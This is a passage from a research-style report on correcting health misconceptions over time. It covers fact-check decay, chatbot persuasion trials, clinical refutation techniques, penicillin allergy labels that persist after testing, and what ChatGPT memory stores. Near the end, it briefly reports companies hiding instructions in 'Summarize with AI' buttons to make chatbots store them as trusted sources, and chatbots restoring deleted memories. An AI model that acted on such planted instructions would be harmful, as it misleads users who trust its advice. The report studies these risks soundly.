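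Restating the myth while correcting it even seems to help. WPSU (2017), a Pennsylvania public radio station, reported on an experiment with several forms of retraction, in which old claims had the most influence when the retraction gave only the new information and the least when it stated both the old claim and the new one. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, also found that explicitly reminding readers of the original claim reduced its influence and improved their recall of the retraction. This is probably because people notice a contradiction more easily when they see both claims.

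Corrections usually reduce belief in the claim they address, even among people inclined to believe it. The advice now is that a correction may name the myth as long as it goes on to explain why the myth is wrong. The remaining worry is that a correction may introduce the myth to people who have never heard it. In principle, memory could help here, because an assistant could use stored misconceptions to identify which users need reminding that a myth is false. But the record has to be current. If Marian gave up her theory months ago, bringing it up to refute it only makes it familiar again.

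### How quickly corrections fade

Swire and colleagues measured this with 20 myths and 20 true statements, none of them obviously true or false. Participants rated their belief in each and then immediately learned whether it was true, sometimes with three or four sentences explaining why. Different groups rated the statements again straight away, after half an hour or after a week, and one group of older adults did so after three weeks.

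Both kinds of explanation worked well at first. Over the following week, belief in the true statements held steady, while belief in the myths crept back up. This happened in both 93 students with an average age of 19 and 109 adults aged 50 to 87. Between the first and third weeks, the older adults' belief in the true statements also fell. Swire and colleagues attribute the early difference to familiarity. Someone who has forgotten the explanation but recognises the statement will believe it, rightly if it is true and wrongly if it is a myth.

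The effects of detailed explanations lasted longer than those of bare verdicts, and the advantage was largest after a delay. That advantage held for participants aged 50 to 64 but disappeared in those aged 65 and over, whose belief in the myths also returned more. Marian, at 62, would probably still benefit from hearing the reasons. Many users of health assistants are older than she is, and they may need a later reminder even if the explanation is better.

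The effects of corrections faded even faster outside the laboratory. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team of political scientists showed people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada four fact-checks of false claims, such as that antibiotics treat the disease or that China created the virus as a weapon. The fact-checks immediately reduced how accurate people thought the claims were by 16% to 45%, depending on the country and sample. The team surveyed the same people again about one month later in the United States and about two months later in Britain, and found no significant difference between those who had read the fact-checks and those who had read unrelated articles. The data ruled out a lasting effect larger than about a quarter of the original one in the United States and about a third in Britain.

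In several of the surveys, the fact-checks had larger effects on people who already had more misconceptions or who had little trust in health institutions. This is also evidence against the idea that distrustful people resist corrections. But the surveys did not measure behaviour, so they do not show whether these people would act on what they had learned.

Some participants read the same fact-checks in both rounds. The second reading reduced their belief again, but the first reading made no measurable difference to the size of this effect, and a third survey of the Americans seven months later found no consistent lasting benefit. In the laboratory studies, by contrast, three retractions could work better than one. Those studies put all the retractions in a single story and tested people soon afterwards, while the survey participants spent the weeks between fact-checks hearing news and rumours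 about the virus. Marian's situation is probably somewhere in between, since statins are in the news less than COVID-19 was, but she is reminded of the theory every time she forgets a name.

The survey experiment also had a comparison group that read no fact-checks. Swire and colleagues had no such group, so some of the lasting improvement they measured might have come from other causes, such as people rating the same statements differently the second time.

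A correction given in March may have worn off by September, even if Marian sincerely agreed with it, so it would be unsafe for an assistant to rely on a stored note that she "now understands" her statin is harmless. But a correction that works each time it is repeated can still be useful if the assistant gives it just before a decision, such as whether to renew a prescription. Choosing that moment without nagging her depends partly on consultation technique.

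### Conversations with AI about false beliefs

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a person's own reasons for a belief. The best-known evidence that this matters is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their grounds for it, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effect was far more durable than that of the COVID-19 fact-checks, which fits the finding that detailed explanations last longer. However, conspiracy theories differ from most health beliefs because few people have to make a practical decision about them.

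Trials on health topics have had less consistent results. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children, as far as they knew, had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers. One group received nothing. Another read their government's standard information for at least three minutes. The other two spent at least three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination, which wrote in its usual style for one group and in short conversational messages for the other.

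Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. The table shows how much higher each group's ratings were than those of parents who received nothing. The differences are in standard deviations where Sehgal and colleagues report them in the text.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | 0.53 | Higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
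| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 | Higher | No significant difference |

Ordinary public health material therefore worked at least as well as the chatbot and its effect lasted longer, although parents spent over a minute more with the usual-style chatbot than with the reading. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received nothing. However, 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment, and the trial recruited somewhat fewer people than planned, so it could have missed small effects. Missing answers may also have affected the results, because 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey but left before the main question, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment would not fully correct for it if the parents who left were the ones the chatbot had annoyed.

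The chatbot's personalised empathy did not clearly help either. Parents found the chatbot in its usual style more empathetic than the government material. But in an exploratory analysis, conversations that relied more on personalised empathy were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate, while those that relied more on appeals to outside authority and the benefit to others were associated with higher intentions. The chatbot may have shown more empathy to parents who were already reluctant, so this result only justifies further tests.

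Chatbots look better in other trials, partly because of what they were compared with. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and they answered the questions in the same session. In a trial on bowel cancer screening, a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test but did not affect their intentions about a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange.

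The strongest result for behaviour comes from a trial in China, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents* (Hou et al., 2025). It randomised 180 middle-school classes with 2,671 parents of girls. Parents in half the classes could use a chatbot for two weeks, and the rest received usual care. By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the usual-care group, and 49.1% had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6%.

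This is a large relative difference, and it appears in what parents did as well as what they intended. But the other parents received no leaflet, so the trial can't show whether the conversation made the difference. Many of the parents may never have believed anything false, and may have lacked only information or a prompt to act. The same caution applies to two more Chinese trials that Sehgal and colleagues mention, on HIV self-testing and pneumococcal vaccination. Both improved what people did, but they used rule-based or hybrid chatbots built into health services, which could also help with practical steps.

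None of these trials compared an assistant that remembered earlier sessions with one that did not. The parents in Hou and colleagues' trial could return to the chatbot for two weeks, which is closer to how people use a health assistant than a single three-minute chat. But the trial compared the chatbot with usual care, so it could not have isolated the effect of memory even if the chatbot had retained every conversation in full.

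Sehgal and colleagues came closest to testing a stored self-report. About a week before the conversation, parents rated their reasons for not vaccinating, and the researchers gave the chatbot each parent's top-rated reason. They did this for every parent in the chatbot groups, so its separate effect is unknown. The chatbot was also told to argue for the vaccine, which made the stored reason an objection to answer. A consumer assistant that retrieves "User worries the HPV vaccine is too new" usually has no such instructions, and it could instead treat the note as a preference and leave the vaccine out of its advice.

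## Clinical studies: how to disagree with a patient over many visits

Patients often return with a belief that their doctor thought was resolved at the last visit. Clinicians have several ways of handling this, most of which begin by asking the patient what she thinks is going on. A doctor who doesn't ask may miss the patient's actual belief and correct one she doesn't hold.

### Why clinicians ask for the patient's account first

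The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman calls a patient's own account of an illness an *explanatory model*. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) suggests eliciting it by asking what the patient calls the problem, what she thinks caused it, how serious it is, what it does inside her body, and what she most fears about the illness and its treatment.

"Anthropology in the Clinic: The Problem of Cultural Competency and How to Fix It" describes an HIV-positive father in California who did not bring his HIV-positive four-year-old son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians assumed that he understood the disease very differently because he was Mexican. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He was a badly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time for so many appointments, so correcting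 his beliefs would not have helped.

Suppose the assistant had put Kleinman's questions to Marian in March, and she had said she most feared dementia, which her mother had. Its explanation about poor sleep would have addressed the cause of her forgetfulness but not her fear, and that fear may be why she returns to the subject in September.

Patients may not volunteer any of this. *Explanatory models in real-world clinical interactions at a pediatric cancer center* examined recorded consultations with the families of 20 children in Guatemala and found that clinicians, particularly psychologists, raised these topics more often than the families did. When prompted, the families discussed every part of their explanatory model, although they rarely mentioned what the disease does inside the body.

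Kleinman and Benson also warn that clinicians misuse the method by treating a patient's explanation as a measurement, like a blood pressure reading, and using it to end a conversation instead of starting one. A memory system makes this mistake easy. Once "User believes her statin causes memory loss" is in the profile, the assistant has little reason to ask Marian what she thinks now.

The psychologist Howard Leventhal's *common-sense model* explains how such beliefs affect what patients do. Leventhal, Phillips and Burns write in *Modelling Management of Chronic Illness in Everyday Life* that people form a picture of a health threat that includes feelings, possible actions, and thoughts about what the illness is, what caused it, how long it will last, what its consequences are and how far anyone can control it. Researchers have found that people who think they have asthma only when they are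 wheezing are much less likely to take a daily preventer. Telling them again that the drug works would not correct their mistake, which is about how long the illness lasts.

Researchers disagree about how well the model predicts whether people take their medicine. Doyle and Mullan (2016), in *Does the CSM really provide a consistent framework for understanding self-management?*, complained that Leventhal's overview of 50 years of the model left out null findings on this question from at least two reviews. Trials that try to change patients' beliefs are therefore more informative than correlations.

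### Changing beliefs after a heart attack

Petrie and colleagues ran the first randomised trial to test whether changing people's beliefs about their illness improves their recovery. Heart attack patients who received a short programme in hospital returned to work sooner and had less chest pain than those who did not. Broadbent, Ellis and colleagues (2009) repeated the test with 103 patients in Auckland, including some with a previous heart attack (*Further development of an illness perception intervention for myocardial infarction patients*).

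Half of the patients received usual care, which included a visit from a rehabilitation nurse. The others also had up to four half-hour sessions with a psychologist, who was guided by each patient's answers to a questionnaire about their beliefs. In the first session, the psychologist explained what a heart attack is, asked what the patient thought had caused it, and encouraged the patient to consider other causes. In later sessions, the psychologist addressed myths, set goals for recovery, brought in the patient's spouse, and prepared the patient for going home.

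Three months later, 25 of 33 patients in the programme who had been working before their heart attack were back in full-time work, compared with 17 of 33 who had usual care. Only 7 of 43 had phoned a doctor or the hospital with questions about their heart, compared with 18 of 42. Patients in the programme also felt they understood their condition better, and this lasted for the six months of the study. They left hospital more determined to attend rehabilitation classes, but went to about as many as the other patients.

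The programme strengthened patients' belief that high cholesterol and lack of exercise had contributed to their heart attack. It did not significantly change their belief that stress was a cause. So the psychologist seems to have added causes to the patients' explanations without removing the one they already had. An assistant could try the same with Marian by getting her to take sleep seriously before asking her to give up her theory about the statin.

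The trial's two weaknesses are that everyone knew who was in which group and that the programme gave patients up to two hours of extra attention, which may have helped regardless of what the psychologist said. The trial is useful here because one professional met the same patient several times, although all the meetings took place during a hospital stay that averaged about nine days.

A trial with young adults who had asthma came closer to what an assistant with memory could do. The researchers assessed each person's beliefs about asthma and its treatment, then sent text messages over the following weeks to address the unhelpful beliefs. Participants' beliefs and use of preventer medication both improved, and the improvement was still present six months after the messages stopped. So a stored list of someone's misconceptions can be useful if the system treats it as a list of things to explain.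 However, the researchers collected these beliefs deliberately, with a questionnaire.

### Motivational interviewing and the empathetic refutational interview

*Motivational interviewing* began as a treatment for substance abuse. The clinician helps patients find their own reasons to change rather than trying to win an argument. When discussing vaccines, the clinician builds trust, finds out what matters to the patient, asks permission before offering information, and accepts that the decision is the patient's.

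Clinicians who use motivational interviewing do not refute false claims directly. According to *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, health professionals have asked for training in handling misinformation, which motivational interviewing does not cover. Some clinicians may also take the method's gentleness too far. One Romanian doctor trained in it told researchers that he or she would never contradict patients again, and now begins with "Yes, it's true" before offering another side. A doctor can probably make that work through tone and a long relationship with the patient. A language model with the same habit would be sycophantic, and its "yes" could be stored in memory without the rest of the answer.

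The *empathetic refutational interview* keeps the empathy but adds an explicit correction. It separates the argument a patient gives from its "attitude root", the fear, distrust or sense of identity that makes the argument attractive. The clinician affirms the root as far as they honestly can and refutes only the argument. The table shows the four steps, with invented wording for Marian. Suppose she answers the opening question by saying that she forgets names and is afraid of ending up like her mother.

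| Step | What the clinician does | What an assistant might write to Marian |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit concerns | Asks open questions and listens for the motive | "What have you noticed, and what worries you most about it?" |
| Affirm | Shows that the concern makes sense, without endorsing the error | "After what happened to your mother, forgetting names must be frightening. You had just started a new tablet, so it was natural to suspect it." |
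| Refute | Explains the mistake and offers another explanation | "But your shifts changed at about the same time, and weeks of bad sleep can make anyone forgetful. The timing alone doesn't point to the statin." |
| Give facts | Adds reliable information | "The statin lowers your risk of a heart attack, so please see your doctor before stopping it, and mention the forgetfulness as well." |

Holford and colleagues (2024), in *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions*, tested these steps in four randomised experiments with 2,545 people, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided. The opening step, asking people to explain their position link by link, reduced their support for an anti-vaccination argument no more than asking them to list their reasons. Eliciting a belief does not seem to weaken it by itself, but may still be worthwhile because the clinician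 needs to know what to answer.

In the later experiments, participants read a conversation between a patient called Tom and his doctor. Tom says the authorities are overreacting and now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. In the control version, the doctor only replies that the COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective. In the affirming version, the doctor first says it is understandable that Tom doesn't automatically trust that vaccines are necessary, and agrees that nobody wants to overuse medicine. The doctor then explains that people can't know in advance how badly a disease will affect them. Participants rated the conversation on scales of 1 to 7.

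| Rating | Control reply | Affirming refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: support for the doctor's reply | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Second experiment: how compelling the reply was | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Second experiment: support for Tom's argument | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Third experiment: support for the doctor's reply | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Third experiment: openness to hearing more from the doctor | 3.7 | 4.3 |

People much preferred the affirming doctor, but in the second experiment they supported Tom's argument just as much after reading either reply. In the third experiment, whose participants were more hostile to vaccines, general acceptance of vaccination rose slightly more with the full interview, by 0.24 points compared with 0.16. Willingness to have a yearly booster did not differ significantly. The method seems better at keeping people in the conversation than at changing their minds. That could matter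 a lot for an assistant that will speak to the same person again, but nobody in these experiments had a second conversation.

The control reply was also a weak comparison because it gave no argument. The fourth experiment therefore included a doctor who says "That's not true" and then makes the same argument without the sympathy. In *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025) report that the empathetic version still earned more support and trust.

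Fasce and colleagues then tried both methods with real patients. They assigned 30 Romanian general practitioners to training in the refutational interview, training in motivational interviewing, or no training. The doctors talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about a flu or HPV vaccine. Willingness to be vaccinated rose by 1.79 points after the refutational interview, 1.26 after motivational interviewing and 0.43 with untrained doctors. But the patients in the refutational group started out much less willing, so they had more room to improve.

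After allowing for this and for differences between doctors, only the refutational interview had a significant effect on willingness, and neither method significantly affected general attitudes. However, patients of doctors trained in motivational interviewing were significantly more likely to report having made an appointment, while the somewhat smaller increase for the refutational interview could have been due to chance. Each group had only about ten doctors, too few to establish which method is better. One doctor also admitted to choosing patients with whom there would be something to discuss, so the sample may have left out some of the hardest conversations.

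Clinicians also use *teach-back*: they ask patients to repeat an explanation in their own words, then re-explain whatever was unclear. This would suit an assistant with memory, because a user's restatement gives the extraction step something true to save. But teach-back tests whether people understood, and Marian could explain the sleep theory perfectly without believing it. None of the vaccine or heart attack trials tested teach-back on its own, so its value for correcting false beliefs remains uncertain.

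### Presuming agreement, and what happens over repeated visits

A clinician can open a discussion about vaccines with a presumption ("Sara is due for 2 shots today") or a question ("How do you feel about vaccines today?"). In observational studies, parents resisted less and accepted more vaccines after a presumptive opening. But doctors may choose that opening when they expect agreement, so the wording might not have caused the difference.

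*Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the strategy at 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. Clinicians at half of the clinics learned to open by presuming that the child would be vaccinated, and to switch to motivational interviewing if a parent objected. The study followed 937 children of parents with negative attitudes to vaccines until they were 19 months old. The schedule includes up to 23 doses by that age, so the conversation could come up at many visits.

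The training made no significant difference overall. At the trained clinics, 22.2% of children were fully vaccinated on time, compared with 18.2% at the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.45, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction in the odds of about a third to a tripling. The odds more than doubled in Washington, but Colorado showed no such benefit, and Opel and colleagues had not planned to analyse the states separately. The result is disappointing because guidelines already recommend both techniques. Opel and colleagues point out that most earlier experimental evidence concerned a single vaccine for adolescents, and that the two techniques may work less well together than separately.

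*Recognising and Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy That Is Not Always Directly Voiced* (2026) offers another possible reason. Parents often express doubt as a technical question, such as whether a vaccine can wait a few months. The clinician answers correctly, the parent says no more, and nothing prompts the clinician to begin the motivational interview. An assistant could make the same mistake if Marian asked whether she could take her statin every other day. Memory would help here, since her remark in March suggests why she might be asking. But she might just want to know, and an assistant that treated every question about the drug as resistance would soon become tiresome.

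Presumptive openings are also ethically disputed. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* recounts Leask and colleagues' argument that the technique encourages parents to acquiesce and could damage trust enough to reduce vaccination. This concern is greater with an assistant that knows a user's history and can choose whichever opening has worked on her before.

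Opel and colleagues followed the same families for well over a year, but they measured vaccinations, not changes in particular beliefs. Broadbent and colleagues had the same psychologist return to the same patient, but only over a few days. Fasce and colleagues studied one conversation per patient, and Holford and colleagues' participants only read about a doctor. None of these studies followed one patient and one clinician through months of repeated correction of the same belief, so advice on how an assistant should word its third or tenth correction is extrapolation. Repeated correction may also be uncommon in ordinary practice. In *Physicians’ knowledge, attitude and perceptions towards vaccine-hesitant parents*, only 11 of 90 doctors reported discussing and explaining vaccination at every visit with hesitant parents.

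### Reassurance and health anxiety

Reassurance differs from correction in that it aims to relieve a worry. Doctors often order tests to reassure patients when they don't expect to find anything. Rolfe and Burton combined 14 randomised trials that compared testing with not testing in 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to be serious. *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* (Petrie and Sherriff, 2013) reports that testing had no significant effect on worry about illness, general anxiety or how long the symptoms lasted. Testing did slightly reduce later visits to the doctor (odds ratio 0.77).

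Only three of the trials measured worry about illness, and their combined result does not rule out a moderate benefit. The findings also apply only to patients at low risk. TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* gives their chance of serious disease as 0.5% to 3% and notes that none of the trials took place in emergency departments.

Petrie and Sherriff suggest that a normal result often arrives after the patient has formed her own idea of what is wrong, so she may conclude that the doctor hasn't found it yet. They recommend explaining before a test what a normal result would mean, and afterwards offering a less serious explanation for the symptoms instead of saying that nothing is wrong. This fits the laboratory finding that people give up a false cause more easily when they have another to replace it.

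Explanation seems to reassure patients about as well as testing, and it is cheaper. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes Traeger and colleagues' analysis of structured education for people with back pain. Clinicians had to educate 17 patients to prevent one further visit, or test an estimated 20. The format of the explanation may matter less than expected. In *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a small pilot trial at a chest pain clinic, about half of the patients felt reassured six months later, whether they had received a discussion or a pamphlet.

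Some people's worry returns however good the explanation is. In *health anxiety*, a person keeps fearing serious illness despite normal findings. Cognitive behavioural therapists think repeated reassurance can keep the fear going. Each answer brings relief, which rewards the person for asking, so when doubt returns she asks again. She never finds out that the fear would have faded without an answer.

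This account is plausible, but Rolfe and Burton's meta-analysis is poor evidence for it. The trials compared testing with no testing, rather than one reassurance with twenty, and the small drop in later visits is slight evidence against the account. Most of the patients were not selected for health anxiety either. Petrie and Sherriff do say that very anxious patients need extra attention because they look for signs of trouble and interpret what they find negatively, so telling them only that nothing is wrong is unlikely to help.

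An assistant available at all hours removes the limits that used to interrupt this cycle. Marian can ask at two in the morning whether forgetting a neighbour's name means dementia, get a kind and sensible reply, and ask again at three. If the assistant remembers her fear, it might mention dementia when she asks about crosswords, or ask about her memory when she has stopped thinking about it.

Memory could also help break the cycle. An assistant with memory could notice that Marian has asked the same question nine times in two weeks without any new symptom, instead of answering each time as if it were the first. It could remind her of the explanation she found convincing, suggest waiting a day before checking again, and encourage her to talk to her doctor about the worry itself. Nobody has shown that an assistant can do this well, and one that misjudged the situation would be refusing to answer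 a frightened person.

In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) expect both false alarms and false reassurance between visits. They also suggest that people who use several assistants may favour the most reassuring one. If so, a company whose product handled reassurance carefully could lose anxious users to a more soothing competitor. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no data on how often any of this happens.

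An assistant also can't give a physical examination, which reassures some patients. In *‘The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had’*, an interview study of Europeans with respiratory infections, a minority valued a physical examination and the doctor's explanation more than any test. One patient began to feel better as soon as the doctor had listened to their chest and explained the symptoms.

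### When the patient is right

All of these techniques assume that the clinician knows better than the patient. That is usually a safe assumption about vaccines in general, but much less safe about a symptom only the patient can feel. A doctor skilled at affirming and refuting can talk a patient out of a justified worry more effectively than a brusque doctor could.

Worry is imperfect evidence of illness. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a small study of feverish children in an emergency department, serious bacterial infection was not noticeably more likely when parents were concerned. This is consistent with the earlier finding that parents of severely ill children usually worry, because most parents who take a feverish child to hospital are probably worried. The study still advises doctors to treat parental concern as a warning and weigh it alongside other signs.

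False reassurance can also delay a diagnosis. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* draws on interviews with people who developed bowel cancer after a normal screening test. Some had taken the result as "an all clear", despite instructions in the leaflet to watch for symptoms between tests. The study included only people who turned out to have cancer, so it can't show how often this happens. But it shows why a line such as "Bowel screening normal" is risky in a user's profile. The result was accurate on the day of the test, but an assistant could retrieve it a year later, when the user mentions bleeding, and use it to reassure her.

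Patients can also be right that something is wrong when the obvious test is normal. *Endotype-informed therapy and effects on illness perception and psychological health* (2026) reports a trial with 250 people who had chest pain but no blocked arteries. Those whose treatment was matched to the type of problem causing their pain came to see their illness as less threatening, and the difference from the control group remained after a year. Accurately telling these patients that their arteries were clear, and doing nothing more, would have been little help with their pain.

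Even a correct diagnosis can drive a patient away. Kleinman and Benson describe Miss Lin, a Chinese student in the United States whose palpitations and dizziness improved with treatment for depression and anxiety, but who then broke off all contact with her doctors. Her family attached such stigma to mental illness that she could not accept the doctors' terms for her condition. On an anthropologist's advice, the doctors approached her again using "neurasthenia", a term she knew from China. An assistant could likewise use Marian's word "fog" without agreeing that the statin causes it.

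These cases show how dismissal can delay a diagnosis or end a relationship, but not how common dismissal is. An assistant's memory could make dismissal harder to escape. A patient whose doctor dismisses her symptoms can see another doctor, who may assess them afresh, but an assistant that has stored "memory complaints explained by poor sleep" brings the same judgement to every conversation. If Marian writes in September that she got lost driving home from work, the stored note would make it easy for the assistant to repeat its answer from March. She should see a doctor whether or not the statin is involved, because getting lost on a familiar road is a new symptom.

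## Observations from medical records and from assistants in use

Medical records have stored patients' statements for much longer than chatbots have, and doctors can test some of those statements. For example, a penicillin allergy entry often starts with something a patient or parent said, and it can stay on the record for decades. A supervised dose of the drug can show whether the patient is allergic.

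### How people acquire a penicillin allergy they don't have

The usual estimate is that about one in ten people in the United States has a penicillin allergy on their medical record. Most of these entries are wrong, since fewer than one in ten people with the label turn out to be allergic when doctors formally test them, according to *Patients’ acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care*.

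When a child with a virus takes penicillin and comes out in a rash, the parent may blame the drug even though the virus could have caused the rash. Other people mistake an ordinary side effect for an allergy. Like Marian, they are right about the symptom and its timing but wrong about the cause. Years later, the patient may not remember the event, and the family doctor's notes may be too incomplete to show whether it was an allergy.

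*Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* reports that 30% to 50% of allergy labels lack the information a clinician needs to judge the patient's risk. Most record systems make the description of the reaction and its severity optional, so staff often leave them out, and a childhood rash can look the same as a near-fatal reaction on a patient's allergy list.

Patients with wrong labels tend to stay in hospital longer and have more infections with resistant bacteria, and they are more likely to receive antibiotics with a higher risk of treatment failure.

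In two studies, tests rarely confirmed a penicillin allergy label. In one hospital, 144 of 146 tested patients were not allergic. In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, two clinics sent messages to 1,284 patients with the label, and 84 of the 87 who completed testing were negative. But the tested patients were not a random sample. Most people who received the clinics' message never took a test, and those who remembered a frightening reaction may have been the least willing to be tested. The share of all labelled patients who could safely take penicillin may therefore be somewhat lower than these results suggest.

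### How the label survives a negative test

A penicillin allergy label often stays on the record, or comes back, after a negative test that should have led to its removal. In *Reconciliation of health records following penicillin allergy testing of hospitalized patients*, clinicians wrote orders to update 145 of the 146 patients' charts, but the electronic record still listed 32 patients with negative tests as allergic. The table combines these results with those from several other studies collected in a review, *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*.

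| What researchers counted after testing | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital patients with a negative test and an unchanged allergy label | 32 of 144 (22%) |
| Records of drug tests in which the result was negative but the allergy entry remained | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |
| Patients whose label came back in error within 12 months of its removal | 15 of 88 (17%) |
| Patients who still thought they were allergic six months later | 23 of 351 (6.6%) |
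| Patients who said six months later that they avoided penicillin | 34 of 351 (9.7%) |

*Antibiotic Allergy De-Labeling* gives a higher upper limit, 51%, for the share of cases in which labels persist. Some of the caution may be justified, because a few patients in the six-month follow-up reported new reactions, which can be a good reason to keep a warning.

In the hospital study, many labels persisted because nobody carried out the order to change them. Only 19 discharge summaries to family doctors included the test result, and 25 summaries were missing. A family doctor who never heard about the test would have no reason to change the practice's own list.

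The 15 patients whose labels came back present a different problem, because someone had removed the entry and someone later added it again, even though the clinicians shared an integrated electronic record. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022), in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled*, wrote that there was little data on how and why this happens. There are some likely routes. Many members of a healthcare team can edit an allergy list, and pharmacies, outside clinics and relatives may still have the old information. The patient may also believe it and repeat it to the next nurse who asks about allergies, and the nurse then records it, as nurses should when a patient reports an allergy.

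Deleting the entry doesn't prevent this, because the nurse can't tell from an empty field that anyone has tested the patient. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* therefore recommends leaving a placeholder in the allergy section with the date and result of the test. Some hospitals also show an alert when somebody tries to re-enter the allergy. An assistant's memory has the same weakness. If Marian deletes the line about her statin and mentions her suspicion again a month later, the extraction step can save it again as if it were new.

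A wrong label doesn't always change the treatment. Among 60 patients who returned to the hospital, the system still listed 20 as allergic, and 14 of these needed antibiotics. Doctors gave 12 of the 14 a drug from the penicillin family anyway. They may have asked the patient or found the test result elsewhere in the chart. The doctors' decisions are reassuring, but if doctors routinely ignore an allergy warning, it will also fail to protect patients who really are allergic.

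### Copied notes, and patients who know better than the record

Correcting the allergy list also leaves other copies of the error in place. Laboratory results, nursing charts and doctors' notes contain allergy information too, and often aren't linked to the list. Notes are a particular problem because doctors commonly start a new one by copying text from the last, so a sentence that was wrong in 2019 can appear in every note up to 2026. A later reader may take ten notes by five doctors as ten confirmations, although only one person ever asked the patient.

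An assistant that connects to a patient's records will retrieve these copies too, so it can't settle every disagreement by trusting the clinic over the user. In the primary care study, the two clinics removed the label from 110 patients, about a quarter of them apparently without a new test. Some of these patients had already passed an allergy test at another institution, but nobody had updated their record. In other cases, the record named the wrong antibiotic. The patient's own account was better evidence than the record, and staff discovered the error only by asking.

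Marian's clinic could be wrong about her in the same way. US clinics must by law consider a patient's request to amend her record, but she has to notice the error first. An assistant could help by asking her about any differences between her account and the record. If it silently preferred either one, it would sometimes hide the correct version.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

The most direct evidence about what chatbot memory contains comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference, 2026). The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The 80 histories contained 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users.

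Dash and colleagues searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found such a phrase in 84 cases, or 4% of the memory entries. Their best-known finding, that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries on its own initiative, counts all the others. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) repeats that finding and says users explicitly requested only 4%. Both claims are broader than what the study measured.

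A keyword search can miss requests. All the phrases the paper lists are English, while many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, and the search would also miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". It can also count messages that aren't requests, such as a question about a grocery store. Still, it would have to have missed more than 300 requests for ChatGPT's share to fall below 80%. The main conclusion, that ChatGPT usually decided which of the things users told it to keep, is therefore safe, even if the exact percentage isn't.

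The entries also held personal data, which includes names, in 28% of cases. Columbia Journalism Review reports this as the share containing information that European law classes as sensitive, but only 7% of the entries contained the specially protected kinds, most commonly health information. Among users with memories, about 35% had health information in them. OpenAI's stated policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

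Some entries closely resemble Marian's. One records that a user finds marijuana helps them slow down and not rush through tasks, which is a personal theory about what a drug does. Another records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they lack money and have limited access to doctors. Roughly 6% of all entries were about beliefs. Dash and colleagues did not check how many of these were false.

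The researchers checked whether the entries matched what users had said. A language model rated 77% as restating or summarising the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them, leaving 9% with weak support or none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that the model was not given.

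This result is reassuring about invented memories, but it provides little evidence about misconceptions. "User's statin causes memory loss" would score well, because Marian more or less said it. The comparison also used only the users' messages and earlier memories, not ChatGPT's replies, so it could not show whether an entry had left out a correction.

Dash and colleagues also suggest that old memories may influence new ones. On average, 70% of the words in an entry appeared in the current conversation or the memories saved during it. The figure rose to 84% when they included memories from the user's earlier conversations. Some of that increase must be coincidence, because a longer text contains more words to match.

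The study covers the older system of saved notes, where each entry can be traced to when it was created. It can't show what is kept by the background process that replaced those notes. Deletion may also be unreliable. Columbia Journalism Review describes July 2025 tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back, much as the penicillin label returns. False statements can also enter memory without the user's involvement. Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make the user's chatbot remember the company as a trusted source.

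### Joe Riley and the refused treatment

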